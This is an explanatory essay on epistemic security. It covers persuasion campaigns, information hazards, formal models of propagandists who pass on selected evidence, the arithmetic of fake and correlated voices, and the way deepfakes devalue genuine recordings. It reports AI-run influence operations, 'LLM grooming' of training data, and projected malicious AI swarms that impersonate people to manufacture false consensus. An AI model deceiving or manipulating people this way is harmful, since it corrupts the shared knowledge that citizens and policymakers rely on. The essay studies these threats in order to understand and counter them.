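# Persuasion campaigns and epistemic security: how manipulated information damages shared knowledge

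## What epistemic security, persuasion campaigns and information hazards are

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which its members produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Researchers who use the term see these processes as something like a power grid, in that other activities depend on them and people can damage them.

A persuasion campaign is an organised effort to change what many people believe or do. Advertisers, charities, health ministries and political parties all run them, and most do not damage people's understanding of the facts. Some do, by spreading falsehoods, faking public agreement or making people doubt reliable sources. The extent of the harm is disputed. In controlled experiments, a message or a conversation with a chatbot can measurably shift opinions, but researchers who study real campaigns often struggle to find any effect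 on the public.

Information hazard is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The idea applies to persuasion campaigns because campaigners can mislead people with facts, and accurate reporting about campaigns can also cause harm.

### The processes and what weakens them

The definition of epistemic security comes from *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on workshops that the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held with the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The definition covers three stages. Laboratories, newsrooms and statistical offices produce information, broadcasters, platforms and messaging apps distribute it, and readers, editors and courts assess it, deciding which claims and sources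 to believe.

Each stage can fail separately. Production suffers when harassers drive researchers, journalists and fact-checkers out of their work, a tactic that the United Nations' *From Principles to Practice* (2025) lists among the main risks. Distribution failed before the riots of summer 2024 in Britain, when officials were slow to report on an attack in Southport and fabricated stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime (Seger, 2026, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*). The workshops illustrated a failure of assessment with an invented case, "epistemic babble", in which the general public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

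Because epistemic security is defined by processes, a society can hold many false beliefs and still be fairly secure if its ways of catching errors work. A population could be badly insecure even if a censor kept its beliefs accurate for a while. Epistemic security matters in practice because people who disagree about whether an emergency exists, or whether the proposed remedy works, are less likely to act together.

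Participants worked through six hypothetical crises, among them a pandemic, an economic collapse and a state fake-news campaign, and mapped who could interfere with whom. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes four weaknesses that kept turning up:

- Adversaries can spread false information more easily and more widely than before. The full report adds "blunderers", who interfere without meaning to.
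- Information is so abundant that attention runs short. Essential messages miss some of the people who need them, and publishers trade accuracy for whatever catches the eye.
- Insular communities form quickly online, reject information that challenges their views, and persist.
- Recommendation algorithms and language-processing systems stand between source and reader, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust the source.

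Attention can run short, and a community can close itself off, without anyone intending harm. A campaign is therefore one of several causes of epistemic damage, though a campaigner can exploit all the others. The list rests on expert judgement about imaginary cases, so it is a guide to where trouble might start but not to how much each weakness matters. Seger and colleagues also warn against fixing the four weaknesses one by one, because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, an official badge for trustworthy news outlets might help a hurried reader but confirm the suspicions of a closed community.

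Nobody has settled on a way to measure epistemic security. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes five possible indicators. One is the share of widely seen media with provenance, meaning verifiable information on who made a piece of content and how it was altered. The others are how long a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic, how much controlled exposure to synthetic content changes people's beliefs or behaviour, how much work it takes to authenticate a claim, and how reliably investigators can trace content to its source while adversaries adapt.

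### Cognitive security and information integrity

Cognitive security, a term easily confused with epistemic security, concerns the judgement of individuals and small teams. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, define it as the degree to which people rely on true and helpful information over other information when they make judgements and decisions. They propose observing it through what people rate as true, what they do, and what they pass on.

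People sometimes share claims they don't believe. A man may correctly judge that a story is probably false and share it anyway because his friends will respond to it. His discernment (how much more often he believes true claims than false ones) is fine, but he has still made the information available to everyone else worse. Conversely, a society of mediocre judges can do well if its editors, courts and scientific journals filter competently. Military writers go further and speak of cognitive warfare, which Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) describe in *Cognitive Warfare* as a contest in which each side tries to degrade the other's perception and decisions while protecting its own.

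The term "information integrity" originally referred to content. The United Nations' *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023) defines it as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information. *Epistemic security*, a toolkit page from GFMD, a network of media-support organisations, distinguishes information integrity, which concerns the quality of content, from epistemic security, which concerns the stability of the system by which a society knows things.

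That distinction has since blurred. By 2025 the United Nations was describing information integrity as an ecosystem in which reliable information is available to all, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, likewise defines it by the information environment. The change addresses a criticism, reported in Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, that a narrow focus on accuracy overlooks the people and institutions behind the information and can give governments an excuse to control what citizens post. In its wider sense, information integrity overlaps heavily with epistemic security, so readers have to check which sense a document uses.

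### Persuasion, manipulation, falsehood and covert influence

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. A health agency practises rational persuasion when it publishes trial results and asks people to get vaccinated based on those results. Its aim is open, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when people examine it.

Manipulation is harder to define. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. A standard example is guilt-tripping someone into a donation. Philosophers have proposed two simple tests, that manipulation is hidden influence and that it bypasses reason, but both face counterexamples. Many researchers point out that manipulation need not be hidden, since the donor may see exactly what the fundraiser is doing and give anyway. Against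 the second test, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of testimony, which people often accept without conscious reasoning because they think well of the speaker, usually without being manipulated. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that no definition will capture manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where the line falls.

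Misinformation is false or misleading content, such as a bogus cure that a woman forwards to her family because she believes in it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread in order to deceive, for example by cloning a newspaper's website and publishing invented articles under its name. The United Nations uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people share in good faith, but acknowledges that the two are often hard to tell apart. Intent is seldom visible from outside, and a story that starts as a deliberate lie may soon be shared by many people who believe it, so it is convenient to use "misinformation" for both.

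An influence operation is a persuasion campaign that hides who runs it or what they want. Its content can be true, false or opinion, because the deception is about the speaker. In June 2026 OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably of Chinese origin, whose users generated short comments and political cartoons criticising US tariffs and technology policy (OpenAI, *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign*, 2026). Many Americans openly criticise tariffs too, but this was an influence operation because the people behind the comments hid who they were while joining an American argument. In August OpenAI banned accounts from Russia whose users were promoting the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

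A campaigner can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose foreign-born residents make up 5 per cent of a town and commit 5 per cent of its crimes, 50 out of 1,000 in a year. Someone runs a news feed that reports those 50 crimes accurately and ignores the other 950. A follower who takes the feed for a fair sample will conclude that foreign-born residents commit nearly all the crime in town. Allred and colleagues use the word "paltering" for truthful information that aims to mislead. Whether the feed counts as disinformation depends on the definition. The United Nations brief requires inaccuracy, while a UNESCO definition that it cites also covers misleading content. The wider definition suits the study of campaigns better, because a fact-checker could check every item in the feed and find nothing to correct.

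### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom excludes false information because many of its harms are obvious, so a campaign's lies are not information hazards, however dangerous they may be. Convergence Analysis, a research group, also points out that the term refers to a risk, which may never lead to harm, and that the person at risk need not be the one who learns the information.

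Bostrom's catalogue runs to some thirty types. Three matter most for persuasion campaigns:

- A *norm hazard* arises when information upsets expectations that hold a useful social norm in place. Where people believe corruption is rare, honesty pays and most stay honest. Convince them that everyone else takes bribes and honesty becomes a losing strategy, even for those who would prefer it.
- A *recognition hazard* arises when a social fiction survives only because nobody acknowledges publicly what everyone knows. Bostrom's example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both know, both pretend otherwise, and only an open remark makes it embarrassing.
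- A *template hazard* arises when people copy a model. The model may be a person's conduct or a firm's way of organising itself.

The concept applies to campaigns in three ways, starting with selected facts. Each accurate crime report in the town feed misleads readers because they don't see the rest. Bostrom uses a separate term, ideological hazard, for facts that mislead by combining with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge, and notes that the best response to partial information may be more information. Here that would mean publishing the other 950 crimes.

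Real cases tend to mix truth and falsehood. In 2019 false rumours that Britain's Metro Bank was in trouble spread on WhatsApp, and customers withdrew money though the bank was solvent. Seger observes that the bank's share price really was falling, which made the rumours more credible. Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers true information like the share price but not false rumours. Releasing a large volume of information can serve the same purpose as selecting it. Bostrom mentions lawyers who answer a demand for documents with so much irrelevant paper that nobody finds the incriminating page in time for the trial.

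True news of manipulation is also hazardous. A reader who learns that some accounts on a forum are fake, but cannot tell which, has reason to trust every account less, including the honest ones. This is a norm hazard, much like the fear of forged notes that makes people reluctant to accept good ones. Public recognition can make it worse. Regular users may each have suspected for years that some accounts were paid, yet carried on debating as though none were. Once an official exposure makes the problem common knowledge, some will stop taking part. Such news also lets a guilty person caught on a genuine recording more plausibly call it a fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

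Publishing methods can also create an information hazard. Investigators describe how an operation worked so that others can recognise the next one, but a would-be operator can use the same description as a template. The DISARM framework, a structured catalogue of manipulators' tactics, is meant for analysts and for teams that rehearse attacks to test defences, but manipulators can use it too. Bostrom adds that pointing to an especially effective method can raise the risk even when the method is already public, because an adversary would otherwise have to search through a very large number of possibilities to find it. He calls this an attention hazard.

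Bostrom thinks that the right response to an information hazard is often to proceed as though it did not exist, and observes that clumsy suppression tends to draw attention to whatever it targets. He suggests that the strongest argument for near-unlimited free speech may be a norm hazard, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and convenient exceptions could wear them away. Whether to publicise a particular campaign therefore depends on how many people already know of it and what they could do with the knowledge.

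### How to read an effect size

Researchers often report the results of persuasion experiments in standard deviations (SD). Suppose people rate a carbon tax from 0 to 100, and the ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. Researchers show one group a message in favour of the tax and show a comparison group nothing. If the first group then averages 55 and the second stays at 50, the effect is (55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2 SD. Dividing by the spread lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it also means that the same five-point shift is a larger SD effect among people who already hold similar views than among people who are sharply divided.

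If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 58th. The number of people who change sides depends on the rating that separates the two sides. If that rating is 50, support for the tax rises from 50 to 58 per cent. For something that only people at least two standard deviations above the original average would do, such as joining a blockade, the share rises from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent, which is still small but more than half as large again.

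A message's effect on a society differs from its effect in an experiment, because experimenters make sure that participants see the message, whereas a campaigner has to compete for attention. As a rough guide, the average shift across a population equals the share of people who take the message in, times the effect on each of them, times the fraction of the effect that lasts. If 5 per cent take in the carbon-tax message and half the effect survives until it is measured, the result is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005 SD, or an eighth of a point on the 100-point scale. To detect a shift that small by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to compare two groups of more than 600,000 people each. A field study that finds nothing may therefore be consistent with a real effect in the laboratory, though the effect on the population may also be too small to matter. Rushing and colleagues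 point out that counts of views and shares measure how far content travelled, not whether it worsened anyone's judgement.

The multiplication also assumes that people never influence one another. Collective epistemics, the study of how groups as distinct from individuals come to hold true or false beliefs, covers what happens when they do. Bostrom imagines hundreds of fans driving to a music festival who reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each has a hazy memory of the way, which is correct two times in three. The first two drivers trust their memories and both turn right. The third remembers "left" but gives more weight to the two earlier drivers' choices than to one memory, and so turns right too, as does everyone behind.

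There is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two drivers were both wrong and every fan gets lost. In thick fog, where nobody can see the car ahead, about two thirds would arrive. Yet copying is sensible for each driver, because on the same numbers someone far back in the queue who follows the others is right four times in five, which is better than relying on memory alone. Copying makes the group more accurate on average, but it also lets two wrong drivers get everyone lost.

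A campaign can also change what people think others believe without changing their own opinions. In a global survey cited by the United Nations, 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but on average they underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who would do the same by 26 percentage points. Someone who controls many accounts can exploit that gap by creating a false consensus, the appearance that many independent people agree. Politicians and journalists may mistake this manufactured opposition to climate action for real opposition and respond to it, which then makes the original misperception look well founded. An experimenter who measured only people's private attitudes to climate policy would find no effect.

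## Models of how selected evidence and fake voices mislead a group

With formal models, unlike field studies, researchers can fix the truth in advance, run the same debate with and without a campaigner, and compare what people end up believing. They can't learn from this how often real campaigns succeed, but they can learn what a campaign needs to work. Researchers have reasonably clear models of two methods: passing on a slanted selection of true evidence, and inventing people who appear to agree.

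### A propagandist who passes on only real results

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled the tobacco industry's campaign to make the dangers of smoking look uncertain. In their model, scientists gather evidence, policymakers listen to scientists but gather none themselves, and one propagandist watches every scientist and talks to every policymaker.

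The question is which of two actions works better, say an old treatment A and a new treatment B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B is in fact slightly better, with a success rate of 50 per cent plus a small amount ε, but the scientists don't know this. For all they know, B's rate could be 50 per cent minus ε. The simulation then repeats the same round many times:

1. Each scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it on n patients. Those who favour A use A, and learn nothing new about B.
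2. Scientists look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with (two neighbours in a ring, or everybody) and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of B, look at the results of some of the scientists and update by the same rule.
4. The propagandist searches all the results, picks those in which B failed more often than it succeeded, and sends only these to the policymakers, who update on them too.

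If ε is 5 percentage points, B succeeds either 55 or 45 per cent of the time. A success is then 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely if B is the better treatment, so each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.22 and each failure divides them by 1.22. The total change in the odds depends only on successes minus failures. Suppose a policymaker starts with a 25 per cent belief that B is better, which is the average starting point. She hears from a scientist whose patients did well in six cases out of ten, a difference of +2, and her belief rises to 33 per cent. The propagandist then forwards another scientist's study in which B worked in three cases out of ten, a difference of −4, and her belief falls to 18 per cent.

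In Weatherall and colleagues' model, nobody falsifies data or does bad science, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists. Yet over a wide range of settings, the scientists all correctly settle on B while the policymakers become nearly certain of A. Without the propagandist, the policymakers end up only slightly behind the scientists.

### When policymakers go wrong although the scientists are right

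Weatherall and colleagues model how a policymaker's belief in B changes on average. Each round multiplies that belief by two factors, Y_S for the scientists, which is always above 1, and Y_P for the propagandist, which is always below 1. If Y_S × Y_P is below 1, the policymaker drifts away from the truth, and more evidence speeds up the drift.

Suppose 20 scientists each test B on ten patients per round, and B works 55 per cent of the time. A study's margin, its successes minus its failures, averages +1, but by chance about 26 per cent of studies come out against B. The propagandist forwards all of those, and their margins total about −16 a round. A policymaker who consults ten scientists therefore receives an average of +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist, and shifts towards A. She needs to consult at least 16 of the 20 for the evidence she receives to favour B on average.

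The propagandist is effective here partly because the policymaker sometimes hears about the same study twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues consider this repetition realistic, but they also reran the simulations without it. The pattern was similar, although the propagandist was less effective, particularly against policymakers who consulted many scientists. In the example above, ignoring duplicates cuts the number of scientists the policymaker needs to consult from 16 to nine.

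More research can make things worse. If there are only ten scientists and the policymaker consults all of them, she gets +10 from them against about −8 from the propagandist and learns the truth. If there are ten more scientists whom she has no time to consult, the propagandist's supply of unlucky results doubles while her own information stays the same.

A propagandist is less able to mislead the public when the question is easy. If B worked 70 per cent of the time, fewer than 5 per cent of ten-patient studies would go against it, and the propagandist would have little to forward. Medical questions are often closer to the hard case, because human bodies vary so much.

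Earlier work with this family of models found that scientists often do better when they communicate less and take longer to agree, because one run of unlucky results can't then sway everybody at once. But the public can do better when scientists agree quickly, because where the propagandist is winning, each extra round of scientific debate produces more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on.

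### Why many small studies help the propagandist

A small study is more likely than a large one to point the wrong way by chance. The table shows what the updating rule gives for average results when scientists treat 100 patients a round, B works 55 per cent of the time, and the policymaker consults every scientist. The margins are rounded.

| Studies per round | Margin she hears from scientists | Margin the propagandist adds | Net pull |
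|---|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 1 patient | +10 | −45 | −35 |
| 10 studies of 10 patients | +10 | −8 | +2 |
| 2 studies of 50 patients | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| 1 study of 100 patients | +10 | −1 | +9 |

The patients and the total evidence are the same in every row. When each study covers one patient, the propagandist can present only the 45 failures, which isn't possible when one large study reports them together with the successes.

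Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run their own trials and publish only the unfavourable ones, a practice they call biased production. The propagandist's best strategy was always to split the budget into the smallest studies possible. Splitting 1,000 patients into one-patient studies gives about 450 failures to publish, while a single study of all 1,000 has less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing a result against B.

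Large studies give misleading results less often, but the misleading results they do give are more convincing. When the two treatments are almost identical, with ε around 0.001, larger studies even come out against B slightly more often at the sizes tested, partly because exact ties become rarer. Larger studies also strengthen the scientists' influence, so the overall effect then depends on the details.

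The model's most useful lesson is probably that an industry can do at least as much damage by selectively quoting other people's research as by producing its own slanted studies. This can happen when a field is large and its studies are small, because honest scientists then produce plenty of misleading results to quote. Quoting them is also cheaper and less likely to end in scandal. Weatherall and colleagues therefore worry that universities encourage small studies by rewarding researchers for many publications. They suggest that funders back a few large studies or that scientists pool small ones before publishing.

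People who don't intend to mislead can have a weaker version of the same effect. In another variant, policymakers get all their news from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study supporting each side every round. The policymakers still reach the truth, because studies that favour B favour it by slightly more on average, but they get there slowly. With ten-patient studies and a 55 per cent success rate, successes outnumber failures by an average of about 0.5 in the balanced pair, compared with 2 in two studies picked at random. Across the settings Weatherall and colleagues tried, balanced reporting never improved on random selection and often did much worse.

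### What the policymakers overlook

The policymakers reason correctly from every study they receive but ignore how the studies reached them, which limits the claim that the strategy fools rational people.

Suppose a policymaker knows that scientists ran 20 ten-patient studies and that the propagandist forwards every one that goes against B. She receives five, each with a typical margin of −3. If she takes them at face value, her odds that B is better fall to about a twentieth of what they were. But she knows that the other 15 did not go against B. A study does not go against B 74 per cent of the time if B is better and only 50 per cent if it is worse, so each missing study is mild evidence for B. Together, the 15 missing studies outweigh the five she received, and her odds should rise to about 19 times what they were at the start.

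The propagandist depends on the audience not knowing the selection rule or the number of studies. Real audiences rarely know these things, and in laboratory tasks many people ignore evidence they haven't been shown, even when they could infer it. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could adjust for filtered evidence, or spot a propagandist whose results look statistically odd. They also warn that some rules for discounting unreliable sources seem sensible but can leave a community permanently polarised.

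They place their model between a story of what could happen and an accurate description of what did, and they rely on historians' work for the claim that the tobacco campaign succeeded. Other models suggest that the danger doesn't depend on this particular set-up. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner added a permanently biased participant to a community of scientists and found that the community never converged on the truth, though letting scientists choose whom to trust helped. A later simulation project, which the Dutch research programme SCOOP describes in its database, used a less simplified model of inquiry in which industry could steer research towards uninformative experiments as well as filter results. The researchers judged the threat plausible even under "highly optimistic background assumptions".

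### How many independent voices a group contains

Most people judge most questions by looking at what others think, without reading any studies. This is often reasonable, because many independent judgements are more reliable than one.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic account of how a group can be right more often than its members. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. Individual errors cancel out, unless they have a shared source, such as a newspaper that everyone reads. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes independence as perhaps the hardest of the theorem's assumptions to relax, and arguably the one that matters most in practice.

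Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number of voices. Take n people whose judgements each vary by the same amount, and let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The variance of the group's average is the variance of one judgement times (1 + (n−1)r)/n. For independent people it would just be the variance of one judgement divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

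effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

With 100 people and r = 0.1, the effective number is 100/10.9, or about nine. A correlation that most people would never notice reduces the group's effective size by about nine tenths. Recruiting more people doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten. A thousand people at the same correlation count as 9.9. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same conclusion for forecasts and estimates, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

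Measured correlations can be far higher than 0.1, especially among AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on classifying how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent expected from independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

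Repeated answers from one model add even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from a single model provided only as much information as one to two independent ratings. These results come from classification tasks, which are very different from political argument, and several of Kohli's models are now old. Still, they suggest that a crowd of AI commentators may contain very few independent opinions even if nobody is directing it.

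### Ten posts by one author

The formula assumes that every voice knows something. Fake voices may know nothing, and then the arithmetic is harsher.

Suppose that when honest people comment on a claim, 60 per cent support it if it is true and 50 per cent support it if it is false. A supporting post is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it is weak evidence and should multiply a reader's odds by 1.2. A reader who thought the claim 50 per cent likely to be true should move to about 55 per cent after seeing one such post.

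If each independent post multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.2, ten posts multiply them by about 6.2 and raise a reader's belief from 50 to about 86 per cent. Now suppose that one operator wrote all ten without knowing whether the claim is true. The operator would have posted the same things either way, so the correct multiplier is 1 and belief should stay at 50 per cent. The 36-point rise comes entirely from the reader's mistaken assumption that ten accounts are ten people.

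If the operator's knowledge were as informative as one honest post, the right answer would be 55 per cent. So with a correlation of 1, the ten voices should count as one, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether the operator knows anything.

In this calculation, moving a trusting reader from 50 to 99 per cent takes 26 posts. Platforms use text messages to check that a new account belongs to a real phone. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have studied the market in these verifications, and The Jerusalem Post reported that a throwaway number typically costs less than 30 US cents. If each post came from a different account, verifying all 26 accounts would cost under eight dollars. An operator would still have to write the posts, keep the accounts from being banned and, hardest of all, get the reader to see the posts.

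Even a few fake voices can do some harm in simulations. *Public and private beliefs under disinformation in social networks* (2023) models a group of 100 in which everyone can hear everyone else. "Conspirators" keep proclaiming one of three wrong hypotheses, whatever they hear. The group's grasp of the truth falls steadily as the share of conspirators grows, and a single conspirator is enough to leave some members clearly less sure of the truth. Researchers have also begun to run simulations with language models instead of equations. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), fabricated claims spread among honest AI agents in every model tested, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) found that AI agents gave identical evidence more weight when it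 came from a high-status agent, especially when the evidence was weak or wrong. People may not behave like these agents, so for now the results are more informative about the risks of letting AI agents deliberate together.

### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that AI removes the main practical limits on this kind of deception. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

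The older method was to have many accounts repeat the same message. That is expensive if people write the posts and easy to spot if software copies them, because investigators look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. A single swarm operator could instead run thousands of personas, each with its own slang, posting hours and history. In the formula, the true correlation between the accounts stays close to 1 while the correlation visible to a reader or detector falls towards 0.

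Schroeder and colleagues describe a "synthetic consensus", in which swarms of fake accounts would seed the same story in communities that normally disagree, so that it appears to have support on all sides. Readers would treat this agreement as evidence and might pass the story on, adding real voices to the fake ones. They also expect people to respond more to an apparent norm than to evidence, so a reader could change their views simply to fit in.

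Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections, and the documented part is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, and others in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods written by people. They also cite deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to target the software that collects text for training AI models, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

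Schroeder and colleagues' main example of an earlier campaign counts against their argument. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran a large network of fake Twitter accounts. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that relying on human staff limited how fast it could work and adapt.

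The swarm is a projection. The article gives no example of one that has changed a population's opinions, and it describes the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward coordinated posting. Swarms could use thousands of coordinated personas, run millions of small experiments on wording and slowly reshape a community's language. The article also mentions trends that might blunt the threat, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. It predicts that platforms will act if users leave in large numbers, though probably only enough to keep them engaged. Its policy proposals mostly aim to detect coordination and make it more costly.

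I think the swarm argument is right, as a matter of arithmetic, that cheaper and better-disguised fake voices make false consensus easier to produce. How much easier depends on assumptions that the argument shares with the models.

### Readers who discount, limited reach and rival campaigns

A suspicious reader is much harder to fool than the ten-post example implies. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a single operator runs all ten accounts, then ten supporting posts and no dissent should leave that reader only about 59 per cent confident in the claim, compared with 86 per cent in the example. This is because ten honest commenters would all support the claim only about once in 165 times even if it were true, whereas an operator can make all ten accounts support it every time.

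An operator could respond by adding dissenters. Eight posts in favour and two against look more natural, but they would move even a completely trusting reader only to 73 per cent. The dissent makes the campaign somewhat less persuasive, although a large swarm could make up for this by posting more.

Real readers seem to fall somewhere in between. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, participants stopped gaining confidence when post after post cited the same expert. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count related information but that people differ widely. In the first study, however, the shared source was visible in every post. The whole purpose of a swarm is to hide that source, so people's ability to discount visible repetition offers only limited reassurance.

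A stronger objection is that propaganda may not reach enough people, or reach them often enough, to have these effects. In the model by Weatherall and colleagues, the propagandist talks to every policymaker in every round. In the example with 20 scientists, a policymaker who consults ten of them goes wrong only if the propagandist reaches that policymaker in more than about 63 per cent of rounds. Reach also limits the effect of fake voices. If ten posts move trusting readers by 36 points but reach only 1 per cent of the population, average belief rises by about a third of a point.

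Low average exposure is reassuring mostly about mass opinion. The model's targets are policymakers, and a campaigner who wants to delay a regulation may need to reach only a few hundred officials, advisers and journalists. Such a campaign could succeed even if average exposure is low.

Rival campaigns that use fake voices cancel out if the same people see both. A trusting reader who sees ten posts for a claim and ten against it returns to 50 per cent confidence in it. If each campaign reaches only its own side, one group ends at 86 per cent and the other at 14, so the average is still the correct 50 per cent, although neither group holds that view.

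With selected evidence, competition between propagandists can help. Suppose one propagandist forwards every study that favours A and a second forwards every study that favours B. Together they pass on every study except exact ties, which carry no information, so a policymaker who hears both learns the truth. Courts rely on something similar when they let opposing lawyers choose their own evidence. This works only if both sides are equally thorough and address the same audience. A journalist who reports one study from each side gives the sides equal time but leaves out the fact that one has more studies in its favour.

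Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be equal. They think well-meaning campaigners could not simply build swarms of their own, because malicious swarms owe their effectiveness to deception, impersonation and emotional exploitation, which honest campaigners rule out. Platforms also tend to reward outrage and fear over careful argument. The researchers conclude only that these factors "might skew" the contest in the manipulators' favour. The models can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much each side spends and whom it reaches.

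## Models of how manipulation weakens true evidence

In the models described so far, a campaigner succeeds by moving people towards a false belief. A campaign can also do damage when nobody believes it, because people who know that fakes are circulating have reason to give genuine evidence less weight.

### How fakes devalue genuine videos

Suppose 10,000 politicians are accused of taking a bribe, and 1,000 of the accusations are true. Someone films the handover in half of the true cases, which produces 500 genuine videos. Misleading footage, such as an old clip with a false caption, turns up for one in 200 of the 9,000 false accusations, which adds 45 videos. A viewer who sees one of these videos and knows nothing else should be about 92 per cent sure that the bribe took place, because 500 of the 545 videos show a real bribe.

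Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.005 = 100, meaning that a video is 100 times as likely to appear if the bribe happened as if it did not. The viewer starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying these odds by 100 gives 100 to 9.

Suppose forgers then begin making convincing videos, so that misleading footage accompanies one false accusation in 20. There are now 450 misleading videos alongside the same 500 genuine ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 10, and a viewer who sees a video should be only 53 per cent sure that the accusation is true, even though the genuine videos have not changed. The forgeries do harm even if they fool no one, because viewers who cannot tell the two kinds apart, and so dismiss every video, also lose the evidence in the 500 genuine ones.

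Viewers lose the most confidence in surprising claims. If a viewer already thought a claim was 50 per cent likely, their confidence falls from 99 to 91 per cent, but if the claim seemed 1 per cent likely, it falls from 50 to 9 per cent. Footage of an unexpected atrocity therefore loses more credibility than footage of something everyone suspected.

People need some sources they can trust without much checking, and the philosopher Don Fallis, in *Seeing is not believing*, describes video as often the next best thing to being there. He uses a measure of information to explain the threat from deepfakes, which are recordings fabricated with machine learning. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) sets out this measure as the chance of seeing a signal if something is true divided by the chance of seeing it if it is false. Mimicry in animals weakens signals in the same way. Harmless milk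 snakes have stripes like those of venomous coral snakes, and the more milk snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from stripes, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, extends the argument to fake news reports, fraudulent science and fake people, and asks which fakes matter. For Harris, the threat to a piece of evidence depends on how likely it is that a convincing fake of that particular kind would exist. A clip of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than a clip of the same politician uttering a platitude, which few people would bother to fake. Most deepfakes are pornographic, and these hardly weaken a video of a minister's speech. The mere ability to fake something can't be decisive, because film studios could stage convincing footage long before deepfakes.

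### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is more worried about the effect on ordinary testimony. People learn most of what they know about public events from what others tell them, and recordings help keep those others honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a particular lie, as it did with Richard Nixon, who denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up. He resigned within weeks of releasing a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. More often, in Rini's view, recordings deter lies because speakers can't be sure that nobody is recording them. Rini calls this protection an "epistemic backstop".

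In the bribery example, forgeries weaken the deterrent against lying. Half of the guilty politicians are filmed. If the chance that a video ends a career equals the public's confidence in it, a guilty politician who denies everything faces a 46 per cent risk of ruin before the forgers arrive and 26 per cent afterwards. Some lies that were too risky before are therefore worth telling, and listeners who understand this have reason to trust all denials less, including honest ones.

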